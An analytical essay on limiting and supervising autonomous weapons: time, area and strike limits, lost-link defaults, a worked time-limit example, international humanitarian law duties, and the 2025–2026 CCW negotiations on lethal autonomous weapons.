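The mines protocol combines timers, fences and soldiers who watch the area. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sorts controls on autonomous weapons into the same three kinds. Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, operating time, area and effects, and make it shut down if it malfunctions or goes out of bounds. Controls on the environment keep civilians away, for example with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone at sea. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

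Boulanin and colleagues want armed forces to combine all three and to tighten one where another is weak. A ship's crew that cannot keep up with incoming missiles should accept stricter limits on where its guns may fire and at what. A weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile and a smaller area.

Controls on the environment, such as fences, need no electronics, so an enemy cannot jam them. But they require people on the spot with the power to turn civilians away. A force that scatters mines from an aircraft over enemy territory has nobody there to build a fence, and under the protocol it need not even give a warning if "circumstances do not permit".

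Supervision can require more people than armies might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that operating robots safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need nine people, whereas each volunteer in the MIT experiment supervised four drones alone. A swarm of 50 such drones would need 101 people, which would remove much of the reason for having a swarm. The rule may be too strict for simple drones that fly themselves well, but having one operator supervise many drones is far from what some of the safety research recommends.

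Slowing the weapon down is another way to help a supervisor. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article by an ICRC legal adviser, suggests that autonomous weapons may have to work at human speed. In the strike-count model, if a weapon waits 40 seconds between strikes, a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to stop it can do so after one mistake. Such a delay would be useless against a salvo of missiles, but a drone that hunts parked vehicles can usually wait.

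### How each device works and fails

Seven devices do most of the work of limiting or supervising the window. Jamming affects them very differently.

| Device | Effect on the window | Depends on | If the enemy jams signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Shortens it | A clock | Still works |
| Area limit | Confines it | Satellite position or stored images of the ground | May fail if it relies on satellites |
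| Cap on strikes | Shortens it once the weapon reaches the cap | Ammunition load, or a counter in software | Still works |
| Restricted target types | Neither shortens nor supervises it, but reduces what can set off a strike | Sensors and recognition software | Mostly still works |
| Renewed authorisation | Shortens and supervises it | A clock, a radio and an attentive person | The weapon stops |
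| Abort command | Supervises it, and ends it if used | A radio and an attentive person | The weapon continues |
| Default on lost link | Shortens it if the default is to stop | Software that detects the loss | Takes effect |

With a time limit, the commander sets a period, and when it ends the weapon disarms, returns or destroys itself. It matters when the period starts. Boulanin and colleagues note that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than when it is armed and searching. If it stays unarmed until it arrives, the journey does not count towards the window. A time limit can fail because a part breaks or ages, as with the mines, or because somebody sets it too long. When its time is up, a drone also has to come down somewhere with its warhead on board.

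An area limit works by comparing the weapon's position with a stored boundary. Outside the boundary, the weapon may not strike and must turn back. Most systems get their position from satellites. An enemy can easily jam the satellite signals, or send false ones so that a drone over a town calculates that it is still over a battlefield. Russia has developed a partial solution for a different purpose. Its Geran attack drones, like the V2U, can navigate by stored images of the ground (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). The same technique could keep a drone inside its boundary where snow or bombing has not changed the landscape too much. A cautious designer would also make the weapon hold fire whenever its position is in doubt.

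The most reliable way to cap strikes is to load less ammunition, because a software fault cannot fire a missile that was never loaded. A software counter is more flexible but can fail like any other program. Either cap is weak if it applies only to each weapon separately. A mine can strike only once, but a single Volcano minelaying system can lay up to 960 of them. A commander who wants to limit the harm from an attack therefore has to cap the total number of munitions used.

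Limits on target types depend on how well a weapon's sensor can tell one thing from another. The BLU-91/B reacts when a large vehicle disturbs its magnetic field, and Weir warned that vehicles other than tanks could set it off. Cameras and recognition software can be more selective. But Boulanin and colleagues point out that a person's or object's legal protection can change in moments, for instance when soldiers surrender, while the signals the weapon measures stay the same. They consider profiles of typical military objects, such as tanks, less worrying than profiles of vehicles that civilians also drive. Planners can add a list of places the weapon must never hit, such as schools, but the list depends on accurate maps.

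Renewed authorisation gives the weapon permission for a short period, say five minutes. Before the period ends, the weapon sends a picture and a request for an extension, and it stops unless a person approves. With an abort command, the weapon carries on unless a person tells it to stop. Renewal is therefore much safer when a radio or an operator fails. However, an operator who has pressed "renew" 20 times without incident may press it again without looking. Boulanin and colleagues make a similar point about approving single targets, where a careless operator can turn the system into an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

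An abort command can take effect too late even when the operator notices the problem at once. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. Herrmann, writing about civilian systems, says that when several automated processes run at once, the interface should help the user quickly reach the one that needs attention. Without that help, an operator supervising a swarm may lose seconds working out which drone is diving at a bus.

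Mines could have abort commands as well. After the Gulf War, American army officials said that soldiers needed to be able to switch their conventional mines on and off, or destroy them, from a distance. More than 30 years later, the Department of War allows its services to evaluate such systems and buy them where "feasible and affordable". A minefield that soldiers switched on only when an attack was likely would have a far shorter window. It would still need a timer, in case the "off" command did not get through.

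### When the link is lost: stop or continue

Because a capable enemy will try to cut the link, the designer has to decide in advance what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can return, circle and wait, destroy itself, finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, or go on looking for new targets. The designer also has to decide how long the weapon waits before treating the link as lost. If a drone waits only one second, it will abandon its mission whenever a hill blocks the signal, but waiting a minute gives it more time to make mistakes. Directive 3000.09 no longer gives designers a specific rule on lost communications.

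There is a strong military case for letting drones continue an attack after they lose contact. If they stop instead, a jammer becomes a cheap and complete defence, and the enemy will put jammers around the targets most worth attacking. If jamming cuts the link to eight drones out of ten, an army whose drones stop when jammed would have to launch 50 for ten to complete their attacks. Its soldiers may be killed by an enemy gun that the other 40 were sent to destroy. Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish a mission after Russian jamming cuts them off, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, which quoted an analyst from a drone regiment in August 2026.

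But most of this case supports letting a drone finish an attack, not letting it choose new targets. A pilot who locks on to a gun before the link drops has already decided to attack it. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that pilots in Ukraine still flew their drones to the target by hand. The article added that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

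If a drone starts selecting its own targets when it loses its link, the enemy gains some control over when that happens. The enemy could jam the drone over a town, near decoys, or close to the operator's own troops. The drone would then operate unsupervised on a mission planned for human supervision.

An army can also face this choice less often by protecting the link. According to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026), Russia has put cameras and mesh networks on the long-range drones it sends against Kyiv. In a mesh network, each drone passes on signals for the others, so one that has lost direct contact may still reach its operator through a neighbour. Russia did this to hit its targets more precisely, but it also shows that an attacker can keep a person in contact with a drone deep inside defended airspace.

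Armies are nevertheless moving towards weapons that continue without an operator. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This shows that one side has the option in a war where both sides jam heavily, though not that the drones over Kyiv that day chose their own targets.

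The best default probably depends on what the weapon is doing when it loses contact. If it is on the way to its area, it can turn back, and the only loss is time. If it is in the last seconds of an attack on a target that a person has chosen, it can reasonably continue, although nobody can then stop the attack if a civilian walks into view. If it is searching for a target, it should hold fire unless other limits are tight enough to make supervision unnecessary, for example when it is used against warships in a closed stretch of sea. This is consistent with Boulanin and colleagues' conclusion that where an enemy may jam the communications link, the user has more need of limits that work without it, such as restricted targets and a fail-safe.

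### Setting a time limit: an example

A commander who relies on a time limit has to choose its length based on how long the weapon needs and how long the area is likely to stay free of civilians.

- A drone flies at 120 kilometres an hour to an area 30 kilometres away, so it arrives after 15 minutes.
- The area is five kilometres wide and four deep, or 20 square kilometres. The drone's camera covers a strip half a kilometre wide, so it searches one square kilometre a minute and needs 20 minutes for the whole area.
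- The nearest village is six kilometres from the edge of the area, on the only road. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour needs nine minutes to get there.

The obvious limit is 35 minutes from launch, enough for the journey and one full search. If the drone arms itself only on arrival, the window shrinks to 20 minutes. But that is still too long, because a car could enter the area nine minutes after somebody last checked that it and the road were clear. The rule is:

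**Longest armed time = the smaller of S and C − A**

The search time S can be at most C − A, where C is the time civilians need to reach the area and A is the age of the last check when the drone arms. Suppose C is nine minutes and the drone arms at minute 15. If a reconnaissance aircraft confirms at minute 15 that no civilians are in the area or on the road, A is zero and the drone can search for up to nine minutes. If the last check was at launch, A is 15 minutes and C − A is minus six. The drone should not arm, because a car could have arrived six minutes earlier.

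Nine minutes is enough to search only nine of the 20 square kilometres. The commander can deal with this in several ways:

- Send three drones and divide the area between them. Each finishes in just under seven minutes, but a shared fault could now cause three wrong strikes.
- Close the road. Civilians on foot, at five kilometres an hour, would need 72 minutes, so the full 20-minute search fits easily as long as nobody drives across the fields.
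- Require a new check and a renewed authorisation at minutes 24 and 33. This allows the whole search but needs a working link.
- Give up the half of the area nearest the village. The drone then needs ten minutes to search the rest, and a car needs 12 minutes to reach it.

The last option needs no extra drones, troops or radio contact, but the commander gives up any target in the half that the drone ignores. In practice, the commander should also subtract a margin for the drone's final dive and for drivers who go faster than expected. None of these measures protects people who were already in the area but whom the reconnaissance aircraft missed.

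By the same calculation, the commander could not rely on timers alone if they scattered mines there instead. The shortest timer setting on a Gator mine is four hours, about 27 times as long as a car from the village needs to reach the edge of the minefield.

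## Legal analysis and treaty texts: duties while the weapon is active

The commander in the last example had at most nine minutes before a car from the village could reach the search area. Letting the drone search for longer would have been reckless and possibly illegal. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has few rules written for autonomous weapons, apart from those on mines. Its general rules on attacks still apply, and the ICRC stresses that they bind people. A machine can detect and classify objects, but a person has to judge whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgement.

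Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but the ICRC treats the main rules as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined the treaty.

### Distinction: will the target still be lawful?

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". With an autonomous weapon, a person has to make this judgement at activation, without knowing which object the weapon will strike and possibly hours before the strike.

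Some objects are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Others are military only because of where they are or how the enemy uses or plans to use them. The ICRC's examples include a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The troops may leave the hotel an hour after the weapon is activated. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, because their legal status is likely to stay the same while the weapon is active.

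The status of people is much less stable. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected within seconds. There is no agreed sign of surrender. Belgium and France, among others, read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to talk. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain.

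The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants a ban on such weapons. Better cameras may make it possible to detect raised hands but not a thief's motive, which a human soldier would often miss too. The case for the ban is strongest when weapons stay active for a long time and when many are used. A swarm that keeps striking soldiers who are already wounded could violate the separate rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

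The principle of distinction also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or activates a weapon without knowing what besides its intended target might trigger it.

The ICRC suggests that weapons using machine learning, along with certain swarms, are likely to be too unpredictable to be lawful. This is convincing for a weapon that keeps learning during an attack, but less so for one whose recognition software is fixed after testing. Even then, tests can't cover every scene the weapon will encounter.

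### Proportionality and precautions

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander has to compare the two before the attack, using what they can reasonably foresee. The law sets no numerical ratio. Both the expected harm and the advantage can change while the weapon is active. Destroying a gun may matter greatly while it is shelling a town and much less after a ceasefire, and the number of civilians near it may rise or fall.

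Article 57 of Additional Protocol I adds duties of precaution. An attacker must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations.

The same article also applies during an attack. If it becomes "apparent" that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. The American crew over Kosovo could divert their bomb because they had a picture of the target, a working link and a few seconds to act.

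### The duty to cancel when nobody is watching

A drone that has lost its link may fly over a refugee camp without anybody knowing. On a narrow reading of Article 57, its user breaks no rule during the window after activation, because nothing has become "apparent" to a person who could act. Under this reading, the duty would require less of an army that sees less of its weapon's surroundings.

The ICRC closes most of this gap by applying the duty to take precautions to the choice of weapon. It argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse an army from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If the army could have used a weapon that let a person intervene before the strike, the rules may require it to use that weapon. The breach would then occur at launch, when the commander chose a weapon that nobody could stop, even if nobody knew about the refugees when it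 struck.

This argument depends on what else was available. An army that has supervised drones and working radios would struggle to justify using an unsupervised weapon near a town. An army under heavy jamming could reply that its only other choice was artillery, which might kill more civilians.

The ICRC also holds that instructions given before an attack are not enough by themselves, because the duty to cancel the attack continues afterwards. It does not conclude that every unsupervised weapon is unlawful, although a strict reading of its position would seem to imply this. Where a weapon does not allow timely intervention, the ICRC asks for an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. These mechanisms end the weapon's active period without checking for civilians, and the ICRC accepts that having one does not by itself satisfy the duty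 to take precautions.

For a supervised weapon, the duty applies mainly to later strikes. The crew of a ship's gun may have no chance to prevent its first mistake, but once they know about it, they have to stop the gun if they can.

### What counts as one attack

The rules on proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition predates the debate over autonomous weapons and does not settle whether a drone that makes four strikes in six hours has carried out four attacks or one. It also leaves open whether an attack begins when a person activates the weapon or when the sensors find a target.

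The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but says that all of these attacks begin at activation. If they began only when the sensors found a match, nobody could make the legal judgement, since by definition no human intervenes after activation. The mines protocol similarly applies several of its rules to the laying of a mine.

Under this reading, a commander doesn't have to approve each strike as it happens. But the single judgement made at activation has to hold for every possible strike, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and until the window closes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. A long window with many strikes is suspect because the commander would have to foresee too much.

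The organisation Article 36, which wants meaningful human control over "individual attacks", also has reason to resist a broad meaning of the word. If one attack could include a whole day of strikes across a province, a single decision in the morning would meet its demand. (The organisation takes its name from the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons.)

Other lawyers put more weight on the decision to launch. In a 2013 article, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that people make the necessary judgements when they program a weapon and decide to use it. On this view, one launch decision can lawfully cover several strikes if the commander could properly assess them beforehand.

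Some government statements also support a broad view. Ten countries, including Britain, France and Germany, have said that military advantage must be assessed for an attack "as a whole", and the Pentagon's law of war manual states a similar position. But these statements concern warfare in general and address only the military-advantage side of the proportionality test, so they do not establish that everything a weapon does between activation and shutdown is one attack.

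The ICRC accepts that a commander may assess the value of each related strike in light of the whole operation, for example when several loitering munitions attack the radars of one air defence network. But the operation must have defined limits, and the commander must assess strikes on unrelated targets separately.

### Six hours over a valley

An invented case shows where the two approaches differ. An army is looking for a battery of four mobile guns in a wooded valley. At 06:00 it activates a drone that carries four missiles and will search for six hours. The target profile is the shape and heat of that type of gun. Nobody can contact the drone because of jamming. Photographs taken at 06:00 show no civilians in the valley.

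The drone destroys one gun at 07:00 and another at 08:30, with no civilians nearby. At 09:30 families fleeing a town enter the valley and rest under the trees beside the third gun. The drone hits that gun at 10:15, killing 12 civilians. It destroys the fourth gun at 11:30, with no civilians nearby.

Suppose that 12 civilian deaths would be excessive for one gun, but not for a whole battery that is shelling a city.

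| What the army knew | Each strike assessed separately | All four strikes assessed together |
|---|---|---|
| At 06:00 it had no reason to expect civilians | The launch was probably lawful | The launch was probably lawful |
| At 06:00 it knew that families had used the road at about 09:30 every day that week | A six-hour launch was probably unlawful, but one ending at 09:00 might be lawful | A six-hour launch might be lawful |
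| At 09:45 a patrol reported the families by radio | The army had to do what it could to prevent a strike near them | The army had to do what it could to limit the harm, but might not have to stop the whole attack |

The two approaches give the same result if the families' arrival was a complete surprise, because the legality of a commander's decision depends on what was foreseeable. They differ most when the commander could foresee the danger and launched anyway. Since the guns belong to one battery, even the ICRC might let the commander give the third gun extra weight as part of that battery. It would not do so if the drone were searching for any gun that happened to enter the valley.

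Assessing all the strikes together has a serious weakness, because a commander could make a doubtful strike look acceptable by keeping the drone in the air longer to destroy more guns in empty fields. Assessing them separately avoids this but can miss harm that builds up. Four strikes that each kill three civilians might all be acceptable alone, although together they kill 12. It would be safer to require both tests, at least for a weapon that nobody can recall.

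Under either approach, the army still has to explain why it chose a six-hour window. With three two-hour flights and new photographs before each one, the photographs taken at 10:00, 15 minutes before the strike, would have shown the families, though not if they had arrived at 10:05. If those shorter flights were feasible, Article 57 gives a strong reason to require them.

### The ICRC's limits and the December 2025 draft

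The ICRC wants a treaty to turn these general duties into specific limits. Another precedent, besides the mine treaties of 1907 and 1996, is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most weapons that scatter small bombs, or submunitions, but exempts some that carry fewer than ten. To qualify, each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The exemption therefore limits the number of strikes, the type of target and how long the submunition stays dangerous.

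Governments have discussed similar limits in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In 2023 they asked the group to agree on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair circulated a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it after each round. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was a provisional version.

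| Subject | ICRC's proposal | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | A ban | A ban on use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires |
| Attacks on people | A ban on weapons designed or used to target people | No explicit ban, but states should restrict use to "military objects" |
| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature | Restrictions on the types of target |
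| Time, area and number of strikes | Limits on all three | States should limit or otherwise restrict all three, and set a defined perimeter |
| Civilians nearby | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Measures to minimise the likelihood of harm |
| Supervision | Supervision and timely intervention as far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism |

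The rolling text says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. "Context-appropriate" allows different arrangements, as the American term "appropriate levels of human judgment" does. The rolling text is more specific about the window than the US policy, because it names all three dimensions, but it introduces the measures with "should". Neither it nor the ICRC's proposal sets a maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. The mines protocol does set numerical limits, such as 30 and 120 days.

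The words "and/or" in the December clause on deactivation matter most for weapons that nobody supervises. The drone over the valley could satisfy the clause with a timer that destroyed it at noon, even though nobody could call off the strike at 10:15. The ICRC's proposal would accept a timer alone only if supervision was not feasible.

Another clause calls on states to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Without it, a drone with a six-hour limit might extend its own search. The draft also calls for measures against automation bias but does not specify any.

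### What changed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was a breakthrough in the general sense that the group now had an agreed description of the weapons it had discussed for years.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari examines the new description of these systems. It covers any set of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening. The December version required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new wording had the same meaning, but Sari doubts this. A network might find a target with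 one sensor, confirm it with another and fire from the closest launcher. The weapon system could then consist of different equipment for each strike, and sensors that merely might contribute could need a legal review.

The rules on human control are harder to compare. Instead of the December phrase, the chair and the American delegation described the final text as dealing with "control and human judgment". According to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the text requires both, specifies how people exercise them and includes supporting measures. Italy added that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could include setting limits before launch, which would allow weapons that nobody watches.

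Several governments regretted what had gone. Austria said that negotiators had deleted important paragraphs, and that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama missed practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, as well as ethical considerations, which the December draft had mentioned. France listed four subjects that were missing or needed more work:

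- legal reviews of weapons that have been modified
- limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters
- the technical details of testing and evaluation
- how to put accountability into practice

The United States confirmed that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modified weapons. Losing firm limits on changing mission parameters would matter most for the window after activation, because a limit on time or area does little if the weapon can change it. None of these delegations said whether the December wording on duration, area, number of engagements and deactivation had remained unchanged. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

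### Weapons that need only nominal human input

Another dispute is whether the description should cover weapons that need only nominal human input. An operator who approves every suggestion without looking has still formally intervened, so a weapon that can't fire without that approval appears to fall outside the category. Including such weapons would recognise that careless approval can have the same effect as none. But "nominal" has no obvious threshold, and the same weapon could move in and out of the category depending on how tired its operator was.

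The chair resolved part of the problem before the report was adopted. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, he recorded the group's understanding that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". The purpose it was designed for is irrelevant. A drone that can complete an attack alone is therefore covered even if its owner always requires approval. Anduril's Altius would probably qualify, although the American directive may class it as semi-autonomous.

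The chair also explained that people have chosen a "specific group of targets" only if they identified the group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it selects which ones to hit, it remains in the category. This explanation is close to the American definition, and it also does not settle what happens when a chosen tank formation scatters.

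A definition probably can't settle whether an operator's approval is meaningful, because that depends on the operator's time, information and training. A rule on human control would address the question better, but it would also have to apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

Türkiye interpreted that control narrowly in the same session. Its representative said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not oblige states to keep "constant direct human control" over a weapon throughout its use. She also said that one paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised.

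This is one government's interpretation, which the other delegations did not adopt in the text. Türkiye is probably right on this narrow point of existing law, since no general rule expressly requires anyone to steer or watch a weapon at every moment. But a weapon that runs without constant control may still need a person who can stop it, and its user must still take every feasible precaution. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

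### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. More than 70 states already supported using the expert group's elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the campaign for a binding treaty.

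On 22 October a wider group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes the Irish-led plan as 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol.

During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a still larger number of supporters. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument, which is a weaker commitment. Either way, a majority was not enough for an agreement, because the CCW decides by consensus and any of its 128 parties can block one.

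Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day of talks. Russia's delegation had already said in September that existing IHL fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

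The conference ran overnight and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Associated Press reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that the talks will continue for two more years, with a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Jurist reports that states will decide only after drafting whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

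The United States also opposed a commitment to a binding treaty and preferred voluntary norms. In September its delegation had asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings to work out how existing law applies. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about how they meet their obligations. Its role on the final night is less well documented than Russia's, although campaigners blamed both countries for blocking stronger language.

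European governments were divided, mostly over how hard to press for a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland helped lead the treaty campaign. France favoured a mandate to negotiate but had said in September that it would work towards one that everybody could accept. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. Britain did not join the 50-state call, and in September it had asked for a mandate with broad support.

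China had asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" without saying whether the result should be binding. India wanted the group to have enough time to continue deliberating and warned against creating parallel sets of rules elsewhere.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The group does now have, for the first time, the task of developing an instrument from an agreed set of elements. But it will meet in 2027 and 2028 under the same consensus rule, so Russia, the United States or any other party can still prevent the result from becoming a binding protocol.
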